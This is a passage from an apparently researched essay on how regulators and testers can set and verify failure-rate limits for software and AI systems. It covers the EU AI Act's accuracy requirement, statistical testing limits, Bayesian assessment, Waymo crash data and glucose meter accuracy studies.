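Suppose noise is always present, glare 5% of the time and scratches 1% of the time. The authority could allow failure rates of 0.5 in a billion for noise, 8 in a billion for glare and 10 in a billion for scratches. These limits use up 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the budget. Rare disturbances can have looser limits because they contribute less to the total. However, the sum treats each disturbance separately, and a scratched lens may be most dangerous in glare.

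The developer then runs gRoMA on correctly classified pedestrian images. If the network fails, the developer looks for the cause, such as glare from a certain angle, then retrains the network and tests it again. As with any acceptance test, an authority would need to limit the number of attempts. Levy and Perl report no measurements from a brake and list a trial on a real system as future work.

A trial would soon run into the size of the sample. If a tester simply counts failures and finds none, the zero-failure rule gives the number of cases needed for 99% confidence:

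n ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹.

That is 4.6 billion cases. Levy and Perl instead propose calculating n from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that the observed rate is below the true rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). When a tester sees no failures, the upper bound on the true rate equals t, so t can be no larger than the limit of 10⁻⁹:

e^(−2n × 10⁻¹⁸) ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

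A computer checking a million images a second would finish the first test in 77 minutes and the second in about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it holds for any bounded quantity, however much it varies, and does not take into account the low variance of very rare events. Levy and Perl admit that the inequality is notoriously conservative and might force developers to abandon safe systems.

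Even 4.6 billion test images are too few, because the failure limit applies to each hour of operation, and a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If any misjudged image counts as a failure, the limit per image is about 3 in 100 trillion, and the zero-failure rule requires some 166 trillion images.

A public limit could still work despite these problems. An authority could adopt Levy and Perl's first stage, choose limits that a test can verify, and replace gRoMA with a random sample of real cases. Many developers could test the roughly 4,600 cases that a limit of one failure in 1,000 requires.

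### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life, but gives no number. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. In its instructions to the bodies that write the supporting standards, the Commission explained that accuracy means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, not a particular statistic.

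In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) defend the absence of a set figure for accuracy. They argue that any such figure results from four choices, each involving a judgement about whose errors matter. Software that sorts job applications can illustrate these choices.

The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market, first chooses its measures. It may count the qualified applicants the software rejects, the unqualified ones it lets through, or both. The provider then decides how to balance these measures. If it combines them into a single score, a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting them separately.

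The third choice is how to measure. The test cases must follow the operational profile, and a mismatch is easy to miss. Suppose half of all applicants are women and a fifth are over 50. A test set of 1,000 could match both proportions, with 500 women and 200 people over 50, and still include no women over 50. The software could then reject every woman over 50 without any effect on its score. The provider also has to decide how to express the uncertainty of its results, for example by bootstrapping.

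The provider can choose a threshold only after that, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across so many uses. A provider that compares the system with human performance, which seems natural, must still choose between the average person and the best one. The right level also depends on what the system replaces. Medical software that takes over a specialist's check-ups should outperform specialists, whereas a less accurate program could still help family doctors decide whom to refer. Some systems might need to do better than people because their decisions are harder to contest. If the task is new, the provider has nobody to compare the system with and must judge directly which harms are tolerable.

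This argument is convincing against one number for every high-risk system, but much weaker against a number for one well-defined use. FDA's limits for glucose monitors involve all four choices, and FDA made those choices once, in public, for every manufacturer. Levy and Perl don't want a universal number either. Their authority would set a limit for each context. The two papers disagree mainly about who should decide. A provider knows its product and can adapt the threshold to a use that no regulator foresaw. But it also profits from a low threshold, and two sellers of the same kind of software could justify different error rates to the same job applicants.

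The Act tries to control this through documentation. A provider must list its measures, explain why they suit the system, and state the expected accuracy overall and for the groups of people it will be used on. But a provider can write its explanation after testing and fit it to the result. If its software scores 86%, for example, it can justify a threshold of 85%. Regulators could prevent this by requiring providers to record their threshold and reasons before testing, which would keep most of the flexibility that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want.

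### A standard that changed its subject

Harmonised standards were supposed to give providers more detailed guidance. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote their paper, the planned accuracy standard was prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". They expected it to explain how to select and validate measures and to let providers set the thresholds.

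That standard, prEN 18229-2, now covers transparency, and accuracy has moved to a new Part 4, prEN 18229-4. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed Part 2 in July 2026 as "Transparency" and still under development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for Part 4. DIN also lists a draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, that is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes transparency.

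According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the new Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy and will not be specific to any sector. A standard that covers both exam scoring and machinery is unlikely to include a maximum error rate. Separate standards for evaluating image recognition and language processing are in preparation.

Delays to the European AI standards have already changed the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October, they announced a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Legislators then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*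 reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, duties for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028. At the time of the update, only one harmonised standard for the Act was available, on quality management. The Commission had proposed to link the deadlines to the completion of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. Providers will therefore have to meet their duties whether or not the accuracy standard is ready. Work on that standard began 16 months before the first duties apply.

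### Who checks the result

Most providers under the AI Act will assess their own systems, compiling the technical documentation and declaring that the system conforms. Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Medical devices such as MRI scanners already go through outside assessment under separate EU law. A system that does not conform may not go on sale, and national authorities can fine a provider that sells it anyway up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy, so an authority that wants to fine a provider for poor accuracy must show that the level was inappropriate, which is harder than showing that it was below a fixed figure such as 95%.

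Levy and Perl believe their certificate would make outside checks easier, because a notified body could repeat the test and compare the result with a published limit. They leave open how far a certificate should protect a developer in court.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and is trying to build a market for independent checks instead. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying the people who assess AI, certifying their methods, and accrediting their companies. It preferred to start with the people, and planned a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. These measures would test assessors' competence but not set an acceptable error rate for the software. There is no automatic penalty if a system fails an assessment, although the buyer may reject it.

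The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations whose systems process personal data to document the error rates they will tolerate. Under its guidance, an AI system need not always be right to comply with data protection law. The ICO would look at whether an organisation set a tolerable rate, measured the system against it and responded when the system fell short. An organisation with no such record does not meet this expectation, even if its software performs well. If the ICO finds a breach of the law, it can order changes or impose a fine.

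An Austrian scheme comes closest to combining a numerical test with attention to context. Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter set out the idea in *Functional Trustworthiness of AI Systems by Statistically Valid Testing* (2023), written while the AI Act was still a draft. They objected that the draft and the work on standards treated real performance guarantees as unrealistic, and warned that certificates without them would create an illusion of trust. They define functional trustworthiness as a quality that testers can establish with a precise statistical definition of the application, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test on independent random samples from that application.

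TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has built these elements into an audit catalogue, which Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues describe in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025). The catalogue also covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy. Auditors have found test data that had leaked into training, vague definitions of the application, and no plan for noticing when inputs change. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer that fails the audit may still be able to sell the product without the certificate.

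This approach avoids gRoMA's main weakness. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, a random sample would count all 70 misses. It also answers part of the objection to thresholds, because the minimum requirement applies to one application whose boundaries the developer must state. Confirming very low error rates still takes very large samples, so the approach suits limits such as one error in 100 or 1,000. Someone also has to decide which minimum the risk justifies, and if the developer and a paid auditor decide that between themselves, the public has no more say than under self-assessment.

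US proposals for independent verification organisations would divide the work of certification between governments and private bodies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025) makes participation voluntary and offers developers who take part protection from some lawsuits. The verifier would measure whatever the government's chosen outcomes require, such as an error rate or the quality of a company's safety procedures. A developer that failed would lose its certificate and, under Ball's plan, its legal protection.

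Under both plans, developers would choose and pay their verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The government can counter this by checking the verifiers and withdrawing the licences of those that certify unsafe systems, but to do so it needs to measure how certified systems perform. If a verifier approves a system because it errs in fewer than one case in 1,000, officials can test that claim on a fresh sample. But they have to repeat the whole assessment or wait for accidents if the verifier simply judged the system's accuracy to be appropriate.

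## Whether a low failure rate can be shown before use

An official can test a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 within weeks by checking about 3,000 fresh cases. The same check on a flight control program, whose limit may be a million times stricter, would take longer than a lifetime. Supporters of statistical testing and of development assurance largely agree on this, but they disagree about whether a certifier should then drop the numerical limit and rely on how engineers built the software, or keep the limit and look for other evidence that the software meets it.

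### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli start from a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to failure is

10/(−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

With one copy on test, the tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies, about as many as budgets allow for such expensive systems, the average wait is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure is also unreliable, because chance can make a good system fail early or a bad one last. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence takes three times the average wait, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

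The argument applies to what Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability, meaning fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. It does not apply to testing a fraud detector against a limit of 1%.

### Predicting from the bugs already fixed

A reliability growth model appears to offer a shortcut. Testers record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then fit a curve to the data to estimate the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program called A1, whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six measurements. The points lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each repair dividing the failure rate by about four.

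A system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per mission allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line falls below that after 23 repairs. But programmers can't fix a bug until it causes a failure, and bug 23 would cause one about once in 107 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the six programs in the original experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. These estimates assume the line stays straight far beyond the data.

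Growth models are useful where failures are common. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted eight of them to 51 months of test records from Waymo, originally Google's self-driving car project. The records covered 528 handovers of control from the software to a human driver. After correcting for the models' past errors, they estimated a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next handover. They consider such forecasts helpful for planning tests but unsuitable for approving a safety-critical system, because the latest software change might have made the car much worse and the model would not reflect this until the next failure.

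### Three versions and a vote

Engineers protect aircraft against worn parts by installing several computers and comparing their outputs. They could do the same for software by having three teams write the program separately, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million, which a tester can confirm in about five weeks at one input a second. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability per input is about

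3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or roughly one in 100 million per hour.

The result depends on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. Nothing makes two relays in separate boxes stick at the same moment, but programmers who work from the same specification may all misunderstand the same difficult case. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together often enough for Knight and Leveson to reject independence with 99% confidence.

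Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version's overall failure rate is then 0.07%, but any two versions fail together on about one input in 20,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

A tester also can't show that the versions are independent enough. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. A tester who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can refute independence, but they can't confirm it to the level required. Separate versions may well make a system safer, but it is hard to justify a figure for how much.

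### Software that a tester can run quickly

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and whose tests run quickly. If every test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing to show that it meets the same requirement. At one input a day it needs 1.3 years, and at one a month, 16 days. An emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act might qualify. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking whether the answer is right may take longer still.

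Modern computers have made it practical to show a low failure rate before use for more kinds of software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated test rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would take less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of one in a million. Within a day it could test every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off settings, so the failure rate would not have to be estimated from a sample. For continuously running software, showing a failure rate of one in a million per hour with the same confidence takes 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thinks stretches "the bounds of plausibility".

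The rig spent most of its time computing the right answers from a formal specification. Without that step, each core could run about a million cases a second. Getting the right answers is the main obstacle for learned software, which has no such specification. A computer can classify a million street photographs overnight, but somebody has to identify which ones contain pedestrians. At one minute per photograph, labelling the 3 million needed for a failure-rate limit of one in a million would take 50,000 hours.

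### What a clean record promises

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli did that year, but from a wider range of evidence. It examined reliability growth models, testing, redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence reached a limit as the requirement became stricter, and even all of them combined fell short of some real requirements, often by several powers of ten.

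One can see the limit of testing from how little a clean record promises about the future. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a program beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is

t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year, and the assessor can be 95% confident only that it will last another 19 days. The chance of 30 more years without a failure is about 3%. Real assessors usually know more than this one, so the calculation mainly shows how much of their confidence has to come from something other than the test.

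Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter without better means of checking them. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ on demand, while a newer design proposed for Britain needed 10⁻⁹. Faster computers allowed much longer tests, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the test results is correct. If there is a 1% chance that it hides failures, further testing can't raise confidence much above 99%.

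Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that the lowest failure rate anyone can validate depends on the system and the available evidence. They were correcting a common reading of their paper, that no software could be validated beyond a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said it would be absurd to set a single figure for both a few lines of shutdown code and a national air traffic system.

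People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same limits. Some cite them to defend aviation's DO-178 standards, which assign software no failure rate, arguing that a certifier is right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini described that policy in 1993 as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They would rather state how much confidence the evidence supports, even if the answer is embarrassing. Society could then reject the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a looser requirement for its early years. They want people to recognise the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk.

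It seems better for certifiers to state a failure rate. A certifier who declines to state one still accepts some rate, and the passengers who bear the risk have no figure to dispute. But a stated rate is useful only if assessors have a sound way to combine the results of a short test with what they know about the design.

### Adding the design evidence to the test

In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor expresses evidence about the software's design as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, and an arbitrary one may make the conclusion more optimistic than the evidence supports.

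Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate meets a strict target ε. The method then finds, among all the priors consistent with that statement, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the rate is no higher than p. For a test without failures, the worst case is a system that only just meets the target if it meets it at all, and otherwise only just misses the claim. After n cases without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

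θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose an assessor has studied the design of a shutdown program and is 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. A regulator wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000, and the program passes 830 tests in a row. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands would pass all 830 tests 92% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would pass them all 44% of the time. Weighting these by the prior gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044. The first is 95% of the total, so the program meets the regulator's condition. Without the design evidence, the zero-failure rule would require 2,995 tests.

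An assessor with only 10% confidence in the target would need about 5,700 tests, nearly twice as many as the zero-failure rule requires. No number of tests can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate.

The saving comes from the 90% confidence held before testing, which testing raises only to 95% in the example. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify priors strong enough for the levels of safety people want from driverless cars. They hope that simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, can be part of the answer, because engineers can verify them by conventional means even if the main software is learned.

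### A prior for a learned classifier

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer another source for that prior. Their team includes Zhao, and their reliability assessment model estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. This is the learned counterpart of the probability of failure on demand. If one divides the possible inputs into regions, the probability is

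λ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …,

where w is the chance that the next input falls in a region and u is the share of inputs there that the classifier gets wrong.

The running example is a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, and the classifier has to label it red or green, like a signal. Suppose 90% of points fall well inside areas of one colour, where the classifier is wrong 0.1% of the time, and 10% fall near a border, where it is wrong 5% of the time. The overall failure rate, λ, is then 0.09% + 0.5%, or 0.59%, and most of it comes from points near the borders. An assessor may want to count the two kinds of mistake separately, because labelling a red point green could cause an accident, while the reverse only causes a delay.

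For real images, the assessor estimates the operational profile from a collection of photographs and makes many slightly altered copies of each one. In the image collections that earlier researchers had studied, pictures of different kinds of object differed from each other by much more than such alterations change a picture. A slightly altered picture of a dog therefore still shows a dog, and a computer can check thousands of copies without new labels. This eases the labelling problem, at least near photographs that someone has already labelled.

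Dong and colleagues check the classifier's answer for each copy against the true label. gRoMA, the certification tool described earlier, instead discards images that the classifier gets wrong in their original form. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly stable but unreliable.

Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that uses a camera to recognise objects. They list the ways its behaviour could depart from its designers' intent, trace which combinations of component failures would cause each hazard, and work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a limit on how often the vision component may fail. They also tried their methods on a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application.

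The estimate can be no better than the operational profile behind it. If the vehicle's photographs include no murky water, the estimate gives murky water almost no weight, however badly the classifier handles it. The distance between kinds of object is also a pattern found in particular image collections, so an assessor would have to check that it holds in a new collection. The model therefore gives a reasoned starting figure for moderate error rates, but it probably can't support a claim of one in a billion. The accident rate at the top of the calculation also has to come from elsewhere. Dong and colleagues found no accepted standard for it and consider average human performance the most promising benchmark.

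### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have become the largest test of these ideas, and they are usually compared with human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. According to Zhao and colleagues, a much-cited RAND Corporation study applied the zero-failure rule to that rate and found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. Showing a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, allowing for some deaths during the test, would take about 5 billion miles.

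Zhao and colleagues repeated the first calculation with their own method. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles of driving, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

A single death greatly increases the distance required. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the more confident assessor would need about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion with one. The method still assumes the worst case, which is now that a car meeting its target is almost perfect. Such a car would practically never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the target was not met. The distance required after a death therefore depends on the best rate any car could achieve, which nobody can check. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car could do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If the best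 possible rate were one in 10¹², the distance would fall from 3.9 to about 2.2 billion miles.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
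| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Chance can't explain differences of this size, but the choice of benchmark could distort them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, whereas people often don't report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06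 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The two analyses use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. The conclusion holds under either benchmark, because Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is less than half of the lower overall benchmark, Teoh and colleagues' 1.49.

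The evidence therefore shows that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on city streets in the places where it operates. Part of the advantage comes from empty cars, because nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in about half of the 64 crashes. But empty cars can't explain why airbag deployments and injuries to pedestrians were also less frequent.

It is still unsettled whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in the 50 million miles, but at the human rate they measured, only about 1.1 would be expected, and a fleet no safer than people would have had none a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, about six would be expected at the same rate. Waymo's count of about three serious crashes includes any fatal ones but does not list them separately. If all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than people would have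 a count that low about 15% of the time. If none were fatal, the probability would be less than 1%. Waymo itself considers the mileage too small to draw a conclusion about deaths.

The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash.

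Waymo's figures pool many software versions, so they do not measure the crash rate of the latest one. They also come from cars already in use, so this evidence did not exist when the service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The cars covered 74,000 driverless miles there that year and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats the crash statistics as a later check. In effect, the public accepted a system on limited evidence, and exposure grew as the record improved. This is close to the course Littlewood and Strigini described for systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate in advance.

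### What each limit requires

The final table gives the number of cases that must run without a failure for 95% confidence, without a prior. It assumes that a person checks one case a minute for 2,000 hours a year, and that a computer checks 10,000 a second, about the speed of Ashmore's method on 32 cores. For software in continuous use, the sample is measured in hours instead of cases. With 1,000 copies running, it takes four months to show that the failure rate is below one in a million hours, and 342 years to show that it is below one in a billion.

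| Failure limit | Cases without a failure | One person checking | Computer checking | Practical before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours | Under a second | Yes, for almost any system |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours | Under a second | Yes, for most systems |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours | 3 seconds | Yes, but expensive if experts must check |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2.5 years | 30 seconds | By hand, only with a large budget |
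| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years | 5 minutes | Rarely, unless a computer can check the answers |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 years | 50 minutes | Only if a computer can check the answers |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 2,500 years | 8 hours | Only for simple software with a full specification |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 25,000 years | 3.5 days | Only for the same software, and only if the test inputs and the checking program are almost beyond doubt |

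## Whether a tested error rate holds in use

An acceptance test measures one version of the software on one sample of inputs, however many cases it includes. A buyer who expects the same error rate next year has to assume that the version and the operational profile will stay the same. The test cases must also have been independent, so that each one added new information. For example, 300 payments by one cardholder reveal less about a fraud detector than one payment each by 300 cardholders.

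In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) wants assessors to take these conditions literally and to record even those failures that another failure hides. The program described earlier that fails on a leap day violates the condition on inputs after almost four years of correct operation. Few products in everyday use meet the conditions exactly, so a buyer needs to know how much the error rate can change when a condition is not met.

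### When rare inputs become common

Suppose a program errs on 1% of common inputs and 20% of rare ones. If r is the share of inputs that are rare, the overall error rate is

(1 − r) × 1% + r × 20% = 1% + 19% × r.

A program that errs on 1% of common inputs and 20% of rare ones has an overall error rate of 1.95% when 5% of inputs are rare. When 20% are rare, the rate is 4.8%, although the program has not changed. It stays within a buyer's limit of 2.5% only while rare inputs make up less than about 8% of use.

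If the buyer can tell the two kinds of input apart, they can notice the shift without checking any answers. Without a shift, about five of every 100 inputs should be rare, and the chance of seeing at least ten rare inputs in 100 is under 3%. If the true share has risen to 20%, that chance is over 99%.

Predicting the new error rate is harder, because a test sample with realistic proportions includes few rare inputs. A sample of 1,000 would have about 50, and ten errors among those 50 are compatible with a true rate between 10% and 34%. After the shift, the overall error rate could therefore be between 2.8% and 7.5%. A tester could instead draw 500 inputs of each kind and weight the results by how often each kind occurs. This would estimate today's error rate about as precisely as the realistic sample, and the rate after the shift more than twice as precisely.

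Weighting works only if the error rate on each kind of input stays the same. Fraudsters change their methods when a bank starts to block them, so a detector may miss more fraud even though the mix of domestic and foreign payments has not changed. The bank can discover this only by checking the detector's answers, and it can't check all of them. For example, it may never learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate.

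### A probability model of the operating conditions

To choose a realistic sample, testers need to know something about what the system will encounter. In the technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026), Wiesbrock proposes expressing this knowledge as a probability distribution and drawing the tests from it. An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day.

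Wiesbrock's introductory example is a program that labels photographs as dogs or cats. It is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its seller promises 90% overall. If a tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs, the program scores 94% and passes. If the tester picks 100 cats and 900 dogs, it scores 86% and fails. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and in those proportions the program is right 90.7% of the time.

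For a driverless train that has to recognise obstacles, engineers would first list what it may encounter, including signals, road crossings and weather. They would divide each characteristic into classes, such as five temperature ranges. There would be far too many combinations for anyone to estimate the probability of each, so the engineers would state only how often each class occurs and how the classes depend on one another. For example, snow falls only in cold weather, and high-speed lines tend to have long, gentle curves. An algorithm would then calculate a probability for every combination, matching these statements as closely as possible.

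A computer draws test situations at random from this distribution. It replaces each class with an exact value, such as 87 km/h for a speed between 50 and 150 km/h, and a simulator then produces the images for the obstacle detector. Wiesbrock would divide the classes further, until the system probably fails at the same rate throughout each one, but concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically.

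The model requires about as much testing as the fixed sampling plan described earlier. For a limit of 1%, a true error rate of 0.5% and risks of 5% for both buyer and seller, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 3,130 cases. The model's advantage is that it makes the operational profile explicit, so a buyer can dispute the profile before the test and compare it with operating records afterwards. If conditions change, testers can also re-weight their old results, as the two testers of the dog and cat program could have done to reach 90.7%. They can't do this for a situation they never tested, and results become less certain when they depend heavily on a few cases.

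The engineers' knowledge also limits the model's accuracy. Suppose fog and ice on the camera are each present 5% of the time. If the engineers treat the two as independent, they will expect both together 0.25% of the time. But if ice is present in half of all foggy hours, the true figure is 2.5%, and the test will include too few of these cases. Wiesbrock's own railway model leaves out some dependencies, such as cars slowing down as they approach a crossing. A simulated obstacle may also be easier or harder to recognise than a real one.

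*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) presents an earlier version of the method with a preliminary experiment on an object detector. Wiesbrock reports that in past experiments even rough probability models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of features regardless of how common they are. The railway trial was exploratory. A stronger test of any such method would compare its predicted error rate with the rate in service.

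### Glucose meters bought in shops

In 2014 the Diabetes Technology Society, an independent non-profit organisation, launched a programme to test home glucose meters that the FDA had already cleared, because nobody was doing so systematically. *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors* (Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 18 cleared meters, which accounted for about 90% of the systems available in the US from 2013 to 2015.

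The researchers bought the meters and strips from ordinary suppliers without telling the manufacturers. At three clinics, 1,035 people gave blood, and trained staff tested each person's blood on six meters. A laboratory measured the true values. Each meter went through one study at each clinic, with about 100 readings per study. Nobody involved could identify the brands until all the results were ready.

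A reading counted as accurate if it was within 15 mg/dL or 15% of the laboratory value, as in the current ISO 15197. A meter passed a study of 100 readings if at least 91 were accurate, which allows for some bad luck. A meter with a true accuracy rate of 95% would pass all three studies 92% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass all three 38% of the time.

Six meters passed all three studies, five passed two, three passed one and four passed none. If all 18 had been accurate on 95% of readings, probably only one or two would have failed a study, so chance can't explain why 12 did. The table shows the share of accurate readings for six of the meters, using results that Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues published on the society's website. The last column uses a wider band of 20 mg/dL or 20%.

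| Meter | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | All readings | Within wider band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contour Next | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Accu-Chek SmartView | 98% | 96% | 92% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| OneTouch Verio | 87% | 98% | 91% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| OneTouch Ultra2 | 92% | 84% | 94% | 90.0% | 97.1% |
| ReliOn Ultima | 96% | 97% | 75% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
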